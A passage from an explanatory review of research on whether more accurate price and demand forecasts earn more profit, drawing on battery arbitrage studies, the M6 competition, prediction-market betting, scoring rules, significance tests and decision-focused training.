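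Petropoulos and colleagues also assume that suppliers can deliver any quantity and that customers wait when stock runs out, whereas in the VN2 competition sales were lost when stock ran out. Only 256 of the 334 M3 series directly record sales, shipments or production, though leaving out the others gave similar results. Planners also often change forecasts and orders by hand, which can undo any advantage a method had in a simulation.

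## Do more accurate price forecasts earn more in trading?

A trader often needs to know only whether a price will rise, or which of two prices will be higher. Researchers studying finance and electricity trading have found that ordinary error measures predict profit poorly when the forecasts are similar in quality, but fairly well when some forecasts are much better than others.

### Direction and size in financial markets

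In *Economic Forecast Evaluation* (1991), Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner asked why companies pay for professional forecasts when a naive forecast often has about the same RMSE. They found that the RMSE and MAE of interest-rate forecasts were only weakly related to the profit from trading on those forecasts. How often a forecast got the direction of change right was a better guide to profit.

Suppose a trader buys one unit when the forecast says the price will rise and sells one unit short when it says the price will fall. With $f_t$ for the forecast change and $\Delta_t$ for the actual change, the profit is

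$$\sum_t \text{sign}(f_t)\,\Delta_t$$

This formula uses the size of the actual change but not the size of the forecast change. Suppose the price changes by +1, −1, +1, −1 and +8 over five weeks.

| Forecast changes | MAE | RMSE | Right direction | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in any week | 2.4 | 3.7 | no trades | 0 |
| A: +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4 of 5 | −4 |
| B: −1, +1, −1, +1, +3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1 of 5 | 4 |
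| C: +10, −10, +10, −10, +10 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 5 of 5 | 12 |

Forecast C has by far the largest errors and earns the most, because it predicts the direction of every price change correctly. A naive forecast of no change has much smaller errors but never leads to a trade. Cases like this could explain Leitch and Tanner's puzzle, since a company may gain from a forecast that is no more accurate than the naive one.

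Counting correct directions ignores the size of each movement. Forecast A is right in four weeks out of five but loses money because it gets the week with the large movement wrong. Forecast B is wrong in four weeks but makes a profit. Roy Batchelor, who has written on accuracy and profitability in financial forecasting, also distinguishes between ordinary and large movements. A trader who earns most of the year's profit in a few turbulent weeks should weight each direction by the size of the movement, as the profit formula does. Granger and Pesaran's point about trading costs also applies, since at a cost of 1 per trade, trading on the four small movements would earn nothing.

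The M6 competition, which ran from 2022 to 2023, scored forecasts and investments separately. Each month for a year, 163 teams forecast the returns of 100 assets, half US shares and half exchange-traded funds. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in the top fifth, the next fifth, and so on. They also chose how much of each asset to buy or sell short.

The organizers scored forecasts with the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities with the outcome and so penalizes a forecast more for being several fifths off than for being one off. Lower scores are better. Giving every asset a 20 percent chance of landing in each fifth would score 0.16, and even the best teams finished only a few percent below that. The organizers scored investments by their return relative to how much it fluctuated, and compared them with equal investments in all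 100 assets. Roughly a quarter of the teams beat the 0.16 forecast score, and about the same share beat the equal investments.

Makridakis and colleagues, who ran the M6 competition, found only a limited connection between the forecasts that teams submitted and the investments they chose. M6 is therefore weak evidence about what accurate forecasts are worth, because if a team invests on some other basis, its return is a poor measure of its forecasts. The studies of electricity trading avoid this problem by applying the same trading rule to every forecast.

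### 192 forecasts and two batteries

Electricity prices follow daily patterns that are easier to predict than share prices. Maciejowska and colleagues tested how well different measures of forecast quality predict a battery's profit from trading on these patterns. They evaluated forecasts from 2020 to 2024 for the German day-ahead market, where traders bid around noon for every hour of the next day.

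Maciejowska and colleagues produced 192 forecasts from three kinds of model. The first was a linear regression on past prices, expected demand, expected wind and solar power, and fuel prices. The second was a small neural network with similar inputs. The third, LEAR, was a linear regression that starts with far more inputs and drops those that don't help. Each model came in eight versions, and they fitted each version to several lengths of data, from 56 days to four years. They also averaged the forecasts from the different lengths.

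Both batteries held 3 megawatt-hours. One could charge or discharge fully in an hour, while the other needed three hours. Each completed one cycle every day, even if it lost money. For the one-hour battery, the profit per megawatt-hour was

$$0.97\,P_{\text{sell}} - \frac{P_{\text{buy}}}{0.98} - 23.26$$

where the first two numbers reflect energy losses and the last is the operating cost in euros. If the battery buys at 40 euros, it has to sell at about 66 to break even.

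The choice of forecast affected profit substantially. In 2022, when prices were very high, the one-hour battery's average daily profit per megawatt-hour ranged from 115.52 euros with the worst forecast to 134.05 with the best, compared with an oracle profit of 143.18. In 2020, when prices were low, it ranged from 0.45 to 4.32, compared with an oracle profit of 6.23. The three-hour battery lost an average of 1.73 euros a day that year with its worst forecast.

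RMSE and MAE were of little use for finding the profitable forecasts. The table shows the correlation between each measure's ranking of the 192 forecasts and their ranking by profit. A negative value means forecasts with lower scores tended to earn more.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Dispersion of errors within the day | −0.78 | −0.64 |
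| Agreement with the shape of the day's prices | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Distance in hours from the true low and high | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| Price gap at the chosen hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

The dispersion measure improves when errors are small or when errors in different hours move together. Agreement with the shape is the average correlation between forecast and actual prices within a day, so higher values are better. A forecast that is too high by a similar amount all day can score well on both measures, and this kind of error has little effect on a battery's profit, as the earlier four-hour example showed.

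In an example from Maciejowska and colleagues, two forecasts have the same RMSE (10) and MAE (9), but one earns 24.68 euros and the other 0.16. The profitable forecast follows the rise and fall of prices closely but at the wrong level. The hours it chooses are further from the true cheapest and most expensive hours, with a distance of 6.5 compared with 1.5. This hardly reduces its profit because prices in those hours are almost as good, with a price gap of only 0.91 euros compared with 13.50 for the other forecast.

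The price gap adds up how much more the chosen buying hour cost than the cheapest hour, and how much less the chosen selling hour brought than the most expensive one. Rearranged, it is

$$(P_{\max}-P_{\min}) - (P_{\text{sell}}-P_{\text{buy}})$$

For a battery with no losses that can trade in any two hours, this is exactly the regret. The correlation of −0.96 therefore follows mostly from how the measure is defined. It is not exactly −1 partly because real batteries lose energy and have to charge before they discharge. The correlation of 0.80 for the shape of the day's prices is more informative, because that measure uses neither the battery's costs nor its trades.

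But the shape measure became less reliable toward the end of the period. Its correlation with the one-hour battery's profit, calculated over the preceding year, dropped to 0.26 by the end of 2024. The correlation for the measure of distance in hours fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year. Maciejowska and colleagues attribute that drop to solar power, which now creates a cheap period at midday as well as the one at night. A forecast that picks the wrong period is many hours off, but trading on it may lose almost nothing. For the one-hour battery, the price gap's correlation with profit stayed above 0.90 in absolute value throughout.

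RMSE and MAE also became less useful. The correlation between MAE and the one-hour battery's profit was about −0.45 in the 2020 data, but ranged from −0.24 to 0.12 in the last two years. Within the LEAR forecasts alone, the correlation was practically zero over the whole period.

The neural networks were the most accurate of the three kinds of model, but their best profits were hardly higher than those of the others. In slides from 2025, Maciejowska and colleagues add that fitting one set of parameters to all 24 hours gave the highest profits for every kind of model, although for both linear kinds it also gave larger errors than fitting each hour separately. The shared parameters probably earned more because separate models for each hour make separate errors, which can put the hours in the wrong order.

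These figures come from the first version of the study. In the revised version, published in *Energy Conversion and Management* in 2026, the usual accuracy measures are still only weakly correlated with battery income.

### Models that differ more

The link between accuracy and profit looks much stronger in a comparison of less similar models. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares nine versions of pretrained foundation models with two models built for electricity prices, in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. The two are a version of LEAR and DDNN-JSU, a neural network that forecasts the whole distribution of each hour's price.

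Their battery held 1 megawatt-hour, lost about 10 percent of the energy in each cycle and cost 25 euros per cycle to run. It could stay idle when the forecast showed no profit. In the simplest strategy, the trader submitted bids with no price limit. In the others, the trader used quantiles of the forecast to set a maximum price for buying and a minimum price for selling. If either limit wasn't met, neither trade went through. The loosest limits were the 0.95 quantile for buying and the 0.05 quantile for selling, and the tightest were the 0.75 and 0.25 quantiles.

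The results for Germany, with total profits over the five years in euros, include the following:

| Model | RMSE | No limits | Loosest limits | Tightest limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 22.59 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 22.74 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 85,416 |
| DDNN-JSU | 24.96 | 130,434 | 122,825 | 86,123 |
| LEAR | 26.67 | 128,843 | 115,036 | 74,324 |
| Chronos-2 | 27.00 | 129,689 | 122,257 | 85,528 |
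| TimesFM-2.5 | 31.32 | 124,305 | 98,639 | 56,884 |
| Moirai-2 | 35.79 | 121,823 | 115,909 | 72,350 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 143,474 | | |

Without limits, the three TabPFN models had the lowest errors and the highest profits, and the two models with the highest errors earned the least. Across all 11 models, the rankings by RMSE and by profit have a correlation of 0.85 in Germany, 0.76 in Poland and 0.88 in Spain. (Here a positive value means that the more accurate models earned more.)

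This is consistent with the much weaker link among the 192 forecasts. Those were variants of three models with broadly similar inputs, whereas Moirai-2's RMSE is 58 percent higher than TabPFN-3's, partly because it can't use forecasts of demand, wind and sun. Within the German results, too, the correlation is only 0.20 among the six models that rank between the TabPFN family and the two weakest. RMSE can therefore help a trader reject a bad forecast, but it is much less useful for choosing among reasonable ones.

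Large differences in accuracy also led to small differences in profit. TabPFN-3's RMSE was 9.5 percent lower than DDNN-JSU's, but it earned only 1.1 percent more, or about 300 euros a year. Even Moirai-2 earned 85 percent of the oracle profit. Presumably, any competent model can identify hours with prices close to the day's lowest and highest on most days.

### When the price level matters again

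With the tightest limits, DDNN-JSU earned more than TabPFN-3 in all three markets. In Germany, Chronos-2 also earned more than TabPFN-3, even though its RMSE was 20 percent higher. Under these limits, the correlation between the RMSE and profit rankings fell to 0.46 in Germany, 0.39 in Poland and 0.53 in Spain.

Price limits make the level of prices matter again. Suppose a model forecasts a price of 40 for the buying hour and 90 for the selling hour, and its 0.75 quantile for the buying hour, which sets the limit, is 44. If prices turn out 7 higher all day, the trader could buy at 47 and sell at 97, for a profit of about 18 euros after losses and costs. But 47 is above the limit, so the trade doesn't happen. It would have happened with a wider distribution whose 0.75 quantile was 50. A model with a narrower distribution can therefore earn less under this rule, even if it is more accurate.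 This may partly explain TabPFN-3's lower profit, although Lipiecki and Weron don't establish the cause.

The number of quantiles a model produces also affects the result. TimesFM-2.5 forecasts only the nine deciles (the 0.1 to 0.9 quantiles). It earned 98,639 euros with both the loosest limits and the next setting, probably because the trading rule had to use the same deciles for both. Some of its poor result therefore reflects how the trading rule handles its output.

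Limits reduced total profit for every model. DDNN-JSU earned 34 percent less with the tightest limits than with none. With one of the looser settings, it made 1,346 trades in Germany, with an average profit of 85 euros each. Without limits, it made about 1,700 trades, with an average profit of about 77 euros each. The limits prevented some large losses but also many profitable trades. DDNN-JSU's lead is therefore relevant to a trader who has a reason to accept less profit for less risk. A trader who only wants the highest total profit would earn more without limits, and would then earn more with TabPFN than with DDNN-JSU.

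Lipiecki and Weron advise caution about the order of closely ranked models. In Spain, the three TabPFN models trading without limits earned profits that differed by less than 350 euros over five years. Some of the other foundation models may have been trained on prices from the test period. TabPFN can't have had this advantage, because its developers trained it only on artificial data.

The best model in the German comparison missed only 7.5 percent of the oracle profit, but forecast errors can cost much more in other markets. *Risk aware battery arbitrage* (2026) cites work on Australia by Prakash and others in which short-term forecast errors reduced a battery's yearly revenue by 20 to 64 percent, with the largest losses for batteries that store only a short period's output. The operators of a battery at the University of Queensland named inaccurate official price forecasts as a main obstacle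 to profitable trading.

### One year's winner

Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, fitted the same linear model to different selections of past days. Their main method, ARHNN, selects days that resemble the day being forecast, for example in expected demand and fuel prices. They compared it with simplified versions and with three standard approaches that use the most recent days. The data covered Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024.

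The full ARHNN method had a lower RMSE than all three standard approaches in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year, but it didn't earn the highest total profit in any of them. Serafin and Nitka conclude that much less accurate models often do better in trading.

The yearly rankings may exaggerate the mismatch, though. The battery traded only when the forecast price difference, after energy losses, was at least 50 euros, or 50 dollars in New England. That was rare in some years. From the published totals and profits per trade, the methods made only between 7 and 16 trades in New England in 2021. One or two lucky trades could have decided the ranking. Adding up the four years gives a steadier comparison:

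| Method | Germany (euros) | Spain (euros) | New England (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ARHNN | 57,918 | 11,250 | 2,938 |
| 182 most similar days | 58,282 | 9,584 | 2,574 |
| 364 most similar days | 58,167 | 10,909 | 2,864 |
| All days, weighted by similarity | 57,333 | 11,629 | 2,788 |
| Average of 6 recent periods | 58,058 | 11,165 | 2,724 |
| Average of 673 recent periods | 57,284 | 11,707 | 2,636 |
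| Last two years | 55,331 | 9,573 | 2,424 |
| Perfect foresight | 74,106 | 20,500 | 6,852 |

Over four years, the full ARHNN method earned the most in New England, although it never came first in any single year. It was third in Spain and fourth in Germany. The simplest method, which uses all the data from the last two years, had the highest RMSE in nearly every case and earned the least in all three markets. In Germany, the other six methods earned within 2 percent of each other.

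The strength of the link also varied by market. Serafin and Nitka measured how much each method improved on the simplest one in each year. In Germany, they saw no relation between the reduction in RMSE and the gain in profit per trade or profit relative to risk. The relation was more visible in Spain and New England, but some methods with a clearly lower RMSE still earned less than the simplest one, especially in New England.

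### Forecasting the profit itself

A battery owner could instead forecast the profit from each possible trade and judge methods by the accuracy of those forecasts. Weron and Maciejowska (2026) tried this in *From electricity prices to profits*, using German and Spanish prices from 2022 to 2024. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) reported finding no earlier study that linked the accuracy of predictive distributions to their economic performance in electricity markets.

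Weron and Maciejowska built seven predictive distributions from the same linear model and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is proportional to the average quantile loss over the whole distribution. Each day, the trader picked the pair of hours with the highest median profit and traded only if the chance of a loss was below a threshold.

The QRM-ave method had the best CRPS for German prices, 16.23, while MS-ave had a slightly worse 16.42. But with an operating cost of 40 euros, MS-ave earned 85.5 percent of the oracle profit and QRM-ave earned 81.0 percent. MS-ave also had the clearly better score for forecasts of profit instead of price, averaged over all pairs of hours, at 14.3 compared with 16.1.

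QRM-ave forecasts each hour separately, so Weron and Maciejowska had to assume that prices in different hours are independent. But when the price is higher than expected at 4 a.m., it is often higher than expected that evening too. MS-ave preserves this correlation by adding the errors from whole past days to its forecasts.

The difference affects the decision to trade. Suppose the forecast error in each of two hours has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 euros, and the correlation $\rho$ between the errors is 0.9. Ignoring energy losses, the standard deviation of the error in the price difference is

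$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} = 20\sqrt{0.2} \approx 8.9$$

If the trader assumes that forecast errors in different hours are independent, the standard deviation of the profit is 28.3 euros. With an expected profit of 10 euros and normally distributed errors, the trader then calculates a 36 percent chance of a loss, when the true chance is 13 percent. A trader who accepts at most a 30 percent chance of a loss would therefore turn down a good trade, even if the forecast distribution for each hour is perfect.

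When trading cost 40 euros, the seven methods' ranking by accuracy in forecasting prices had almost no correlation with their ranking by profit earned (−0.04 in Germany and 0.00 in Spain). Their ranking by accuracy in forecasting the profit had a stronger correlation with the ranking by profit earned (0.71 in Germany and 0.54 in Spain). Seven methods are too few for precise estimates, but the contrast appears in both markets. In Germany, the method with the worst CRPS for prices earned the third-highest profit.

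Without operating costs, the distributions added little profit. In Germany, trading on the point forecast alone earned 90.4 percent of the oracle profit, compared with 90.9 percent for MS-ave, and in Spain the point forecast did slightly better. When a battery trades almost every day, its profit depends on choosing the right hours, and estimating the chance of a loss helps little. With the 40-euro cost, MS-ave earned 85.5 percent of the oracle profit in Germany and 67.0 percent in Spain, compared with 83.0 and 61.4 percent for the point forecast when the battery stayed idle on days with an expected loss.

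Some of that advantage comes from hindsight, because the reported results use the threshold that proved most profitable for each method. But the forecasts were clearly useful, since a battery that always charged at 4 a.m. and discharged at 8 p.m. would have earned only 50 percent of the oracle profit in Germany and 11 percent in Spain, even without operating costs.

### AI systems that bet on events

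Prediction markets provide a similar test for AI systems. People trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents suggests about a 50 percent chance. Prophet Arena, a benchmark that University of Chicago researchers launched in 2025, uses such events to test language models' probability forecasts. It ranks the models by Brier score and by the return from simulated bets at market prices.

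Rankings by accuracy and by profit can differ because a bet pays only if the forecaster is right where the market is wrong. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60 percent and the contract costs 50 cents. Each forecaster trades one contract, buying if their probability is above the price and selling if it is below.

| Forecaster | Says | Expected Brier score | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
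| Correct | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.10 |
| Slightly low | 0.48 | 0.254 | −0.10 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.363 | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster has by far the worst Brier score but earns as much as the correct one, because both buy. The forecast of 0.48 is much closer to the truth than the overconfident forecast, but it is on the wrong side of the price and loses money. A forecaster who always repeats the market price could have an excellent Brier score but would never bet.

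The result changes if the size of the bet depends on the forecast. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor stakes the share of their money that would make it grow fastest in the long run if their probability were right. The correct forecaster stakes 20 percent and gains about 2 percent per bet in the long run. The overconfident forecaster stakes 90 percent and loses about 40 percent per bet.

With no fees, the Kelly rule multiplies the bettor's money after each event by

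$$\frac{\text{the forecaster's probability for what happened}}{\text{the market's probability for what happened}}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the market's logarithmic score minus the forecaster's. So if several AI systems all bet this way on the same contracts at the same prices, the one with the best logarithmic score always ends up with the most money. With equal stakes, as in the table, the system with the best score may not end up with the most.

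## Can profit mislead as a measure, and should models be trained on it?

As the betting example showed, the decision rule can determine whether the better forecast earns more. Under some rules, a forecaster can earn more by reporting a distribution they know to be wrong. Hirsch and Ziel show this for the price limits used in many studies of battery trading.

### Earning more with the wrong distribution

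The trader takes the buying and selling limits from quantiles of the forecast, and a trade goes through only if the market meets both. Expected profit is therefore the chance of a trade multiplied by the average profit of the trades that go through.

A forecast that exaggerates the uncertainty loosens both limits, so more trades go through. The average profit per trade falls because the additional trades have worse prices.

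In one of Hirsch and Ziel's simulated cases, the buying price averages 50 and the selling price 100, both with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the prices are normally distributed and independent, the battery has no losses or costs, and the trader uses the 0.75 and 0.25 quantiles as limits.

| Forecast standard deviation | Buying limit | Selling limit | Share of days with a trade | Profit per trade | Expected profit per day |
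|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 56.7 | 93.3 | 56% | 58.5 | 32.9 |
| 20 | 63.5 | 86.5 | 83% | 53.5 | 44.5 |
| Extremely large | never binds | never binds | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The correct forecast earns the least. For example, its limits rule out the trade on a day with prices of 58 and 92, when it would have earned 34. The rule is at fault because it guards against a bad price in each hour, even when the gap between the two prices is almost certain to be large.

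Exaggerating the uncertainty doesn't always raise expected profit. If the prices average 90 and 100 with a standard deviation of 20, doubling the forecast standard deviation lowers expected profit from 15.2 to 14.2, because many of the additional trades lose money.

The rule also works badly when prices in different hours rise and fall together. This correlation makes trades safer, but a day with a low buying price then tends to have a low selling price too, so the market meets both limits less often. In Hirsch and Ziel's simulations, higher correlation reduced the rule's profits.

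This is a reason to be cautious about the neural network that out-earned the more accurate TabPFN-3 under tight price limits. Lipiecki and Weron, who compared the two models, acknowledge that profit under such limits is not a proper score.

### What profit can't detect

A better rule is to choose whichever decision has the highest expected profit under the forecast. No forecast can then beat the true distribution on average, because the true distribution leads to the best decision by definition. If $a_F$ is the decision that forecast $F$ leads to, and demand or prices $Y$ follow the true distribution $G$, then

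$$E[\pi(a_F,Y)] \le E[\pi(a_G,Y)]$$

Profit under this rule is therefore a proper scoring rule. It is not strictly proper, because many wrong forecasts lead to the same decision as the true distribution and so earn the same profit. A strictly proper rule would give every wrong forecast a worse average score than the true one.

Suppose a forecaster mixes up two of the six hours in which a lossless battery can trade:

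| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected price | 20 | 25 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 80 |
| Forecast | 20 | 75 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 80 |

A battery that stores 1 megawatt-hour and charges fully in one hour buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 6. It earns 60 with either set of prices, so its profit does not reflect the forecast's errors of 50 in two of the hours.

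Suppose the owner has a battery of the same capacity that needs two hours to charge or discharge, so the owner trades half a megawatt-hour at a time. With the true prices, the owner buys in hours 1 and 2, sells in hours 5 and 6, and earns 55. With the forecast, the owner buys in hour 1, sells in hour 2, buys in hour 5 and sells in hour 6, expecting to earn 55 but actually earning 5.

Hirsch and Ziel base their warning about batteries with different storage times on a similar example. A company that chose its forecast by profit would have to repeat the comparison whenever it bought a different battery.

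Hirsch and Ziel accept that there is a strong case for judging a forecast only by profit when its use is stable, as it is for an owner who has one battery and no plans to change it. Even then, past profit reflects only the hours in which the battery traded. A forecast that is off by 50 at midday will probably lead the battery to trade in the wrong hours once midday prices become the lowest or highest of the day. An accuracy measure would reveal the error before it cost the owner money.

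Total profit is also the wrong measure for an owner who wants to limit bad days. Hirsch and Ziel compared seven forecasting methods on German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. When they scheduled the battery to maximize expected profit, the methods with the best accuracy scores also earned the most. When they scheduled it to maximize the average return on the worst 10 percent of days, LEAR-BS, a linear regression that adds past errors to its forecasts to represent uncertainty, earned the highest total profit. But its forecasts would have badly misled the owner about the risk, because returns fell below the level they gave a 10 percent chance of falling below on about 32 percent of days.

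### Testing whether a difference is luck

Even with a good decision rule, a few days can determine which method earns more. Lipiecki and Weron found that daily trading profits were strongly right-skewed, with a long tail of very profitable days. If method B earns 1 euro more than method A on each of 99 days, and A earns 300 euros more on the hundredth, A finishes 201 euros ahead.

The usual way to test such a difference is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. The analyst calculates the difference $d_t$ between the two methods' losses in each period, or between their profits, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

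$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k$$

$T$ is the number of periods, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart. If the two methods are equally good on average, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so values beyond ±1.96 occur by chance 5 percent of the time.

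In the example, the average difference is 2.01 euros a day and the standard deviation is 30.1. Ignoring any covariance, the standard error is 3.01 and DM is 0.67, so A's lead could easily be luck.

The covariances matter because one method may stay ahead for weeks at a time. A hundred days of such data contain less evidence than a hundred independent days. If each difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before and none with earlier ones, $\hat V$ is twice the variance. A DM statistic of 2.2 calculated without the covariances then falls to about 1.6.

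Diebold and Mariano presented their test as valid for any loss function. Franses objects that the losses must have a finite mean and variance for the normal distribution to apply. Trading profits may meet that condition and still be so skewed that the normal approximation is poor over a short test period. A simple check is to remove the most profitable day and see whether the ranking changes.

Small differences in profit can take years to confirm. In Germany, TabPFN-3 earned 0.81 euros a day more than the DDNN-JSU neural network when both traded without limits. If the daily difference had a standard deviation of 20 euros, a gap of that size would take about 2,300 days, or more than six years, to reach a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 1.96. Lipiecki and Weron found that the TabPFN models were significantly more accurate than DDNN-JSU in all three markets, but they didn't report significance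 tests for profit.

### Equal gains, unequal risks

Two methods can also have the same average gain over a benchmark, yet one can do much worse in its bad periods. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) proposes treating forecast gains like investment returns. The gain in each period is the benchmark's loss minus the method's loss, so it is negative when the method does worse. The analyst then applies the ratios that investors use to compare returns with risk.

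The Sharpe ratio divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the gains. The Sortino ratio counts only the negative gains as risk:

$$\text{Sharpe} = \frac{\bar r}{s_r}, \qquad \text{Sortino} = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min(r_t,0)^2}}$$

The Omega ratio divides the sum of the positive gains by the sum of the negative ones, ignoring their sign. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the cumulative gain from an earlier peak. Here are two methods with an average gain of 2 over six quarters:

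| | Gains | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4, 3, −1, 4, 3, −1 | 0.85 | 3.46 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Method B | 1, −8, 1, 16, 1, 1 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 8 |

An organization that would abandon a method after one disastrous quarter should prefer A, because it might never see B's gain of 16.

If the gains are uncorrelated over time, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic equals the Sharpe ratio times $\sqrt{T}$, so a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 over 51 quarters corresponds to a DM statistic of 2.1. The Sortino ratio adds information that the DM statistic doesn't provide, because it ignores upside variation.

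Goulet Coulombe applied these ratios to forecasts of the US economy, with a simple autoregression (a model that uses only a series' own past values) as the benchmark. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, from 2007 to 2019, neural networks reduced squared errors more than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did. But the survey had a Sortino ratio of 1.80, against 1.09 for the neural networks, because it seldom did much worse than the benchmark. Kernel ridge regression, another machine-learning method, had a larger average gain and a higher Sortino ratio (2.85) than either, so reliability didn't always require giving up accuracy.

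The contrast was larger for unemployment four quarters ahead. Random forests and neural networks had similar average gains, reducing squared error by 20 and 18 percent, but their Sortino ratios were 4.8 and 0.5.

These risk-adjusted ratios made little difference when Goulet Coulombe compared methods across 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, because methods with a high average gain in MASE also tended to have high ratios. Adjusting for risk therefore seems more useful for a few important series than for a broad comparison.

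These gains are reductions in forecast error, so a quarter that looks bad in the table was not necessarily expensive. An analyst can use differences in profit instead, but the Sharpe ratio can also mislead when it is based on profit. Hirsch and Ziel found that a forecast made by sampling randomly from past prices had surprisingly high Sharpe ratios in risk-averse trading, because it led to very cautious trades with low but steady profits.

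In another test on German electricity prices, Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, found that some forecasts had a higher Sharpe ratio and profit per trade than perfect foresight. Their battery traded whenever the expected price difference, after energy losses, was above a threshold. With a threshold of 50 euros and an operating cost of 100 euros, for example, perfect foresight of a 55-euro difference led to a trade that lost 45 euros. A forecast of 49 euros triggered no trade and so avoided the loss. When a measure ranks a flawed forecast above perfect foresight, it suggests that the trading rule needs fixing.

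### Training a model on the decision

A company can use profit to fit a forecasting model, not just to compare finished forecasts. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) contrasts prediction-focused learning, which fits a model by minimizing a measure such as squared error, with decision-focused learning, which minimizes the cost of the resulting decisions.

Training on profit is easy for the newsvendor problem, because the model can minimize the quantile loss at the critical ratio, which doesn't require knowing the distribution of demand. Suppose that ratio is 0.8 and the shop updates its forecast after each day. Training raises the forecast by 0.8 of a step when demand is above it and lowers it by 0.2 of a step when demand is below. These changes balance when demand is above the forecast on 20 percent of days. The forecast is then the 0.8 quantile of demand, which is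 the most profitable amount to order.

Other decisions are harder. Let $f(s)$ be the model's prediction from information $s$, $\xi$ the actual costs or prices, $x^*$ the decision that would be best if the prediction were right, and $c$ its cost. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) writes the two training objectives as

$$\min_f E\left[\lVert f(s)-\xi\rVert^2\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f E\left[c\big(x^*(f(s)),\,\xi\big)\right]$$

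The second objective is the one the user cares about, but models usually learn by changing their parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. *PolyStepOR* (2026) explains that a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so training has no direction to follow. The loss jumps at the few points where the decision does change.

Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed a solution in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022), which replaces the actual decision loss with a smoother one called SPO+. Suppose a driver can take route A, which will take 40 minutes, or route B, which will take 50. The driver takes whichever the model predicts will be faster, so only the predicted difference matters. If the true difference is $g$ minutes in favor of A and the predicted difference is $\hat g$, SPO+ in this case is

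$$\max(0,\; g-2\hat g)$$

| Predicted advantage of A (minutes) | Route taken | Minutes lost | SPO+ | Squared error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B | 10 | 12 | 121 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 8 | 81 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 30 | A | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Squared error is highest for the prediction of 30, which leads to the right route, and much lower for −1, which leads to the wrong one. SPO+ is highest for a prediction that leads to the wrong route. Unlike the minutes lost, it also falls steadily as the prediction moves from −1 toward 5, so a training algorithm can use it to adjust the prediction in the right direction. SPO+ is never lower than the actual minutes lost.

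The general version of SPO+ works for decisions with many options, provided that costs are proportional to the quantities chosen. But training with it requires solving the user's decision problem repeatedly, which can be slow for problems such as delivery scheduling. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) calls this repeated solving the core bottleneck and proposes a way to reduce it.

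Decision-focused training helps most when the model is too simple to be accurate in every case. If a model predicts the correct average time for both routes, its predictions already identify the best route, and no training can improve that choice. A simpler model will make errors somewhere, and training on the decision can shift them to cases where they don't change the route.

### Results for inventory and electricity

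Kourentzes and colleagues tested this kind of training on 229 products from a British maker of household cleaning and personal hygiene products. They used simple exponential smoothing, which has only two parameters, the smoothing constant and the starting level. For each candidate pair, they simulated the company's inventory on past sales and measured how far the service level was from its target. They kept the pair that came closest and tested it on a further 52 weeks.

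The table shows how the resulting forecasts compared with those from the same model fitted by squared error:

| Target service level | Error in demand over 3 weeks | Bias over 3 weeks | Error in demand over 5 weeks | Bias over 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +8.6% | −32% | +2.8% | −26% |
| 95% | +8.6% | −48% | +3.1% | −37% |
| 99% | +15.7% | −62% | +8.9% | −53% |

The forecasts were less accurate but much less biased. Kourentzes and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at up to 9 percent, but the table also shows a loss of 15.7 percent. Service levels were closer to their targets than with any of the four versions of squared error they tried, and the stock needed rose only slightly. For a given amount of stock, shortages were smaller.

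Better forecasts may not explain all of this improvement. For one product, minimizing squared error gave a smoothing constant of 0.033, while the inventory simulation gave 0.356. A higher constant also increases the safety stock, through the formula for the spread of errors over the lead time. With a three-week lead time and the same weekly spread, the safety stock would be about a third larger at 0.356 than at 0.033. Training on the service level can therefore correct the safety stock as well as the forecast. This is useful to the company, but the safety stock could also be corrected directly.

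Training on the inventory objective was also less dependable. Squared error had a single best pair of parameters for each product, while the inventory objective had several local optima and large flat areas where the search could get stuck. Kourentzes and colleagues therefore had to start the search from many different points.

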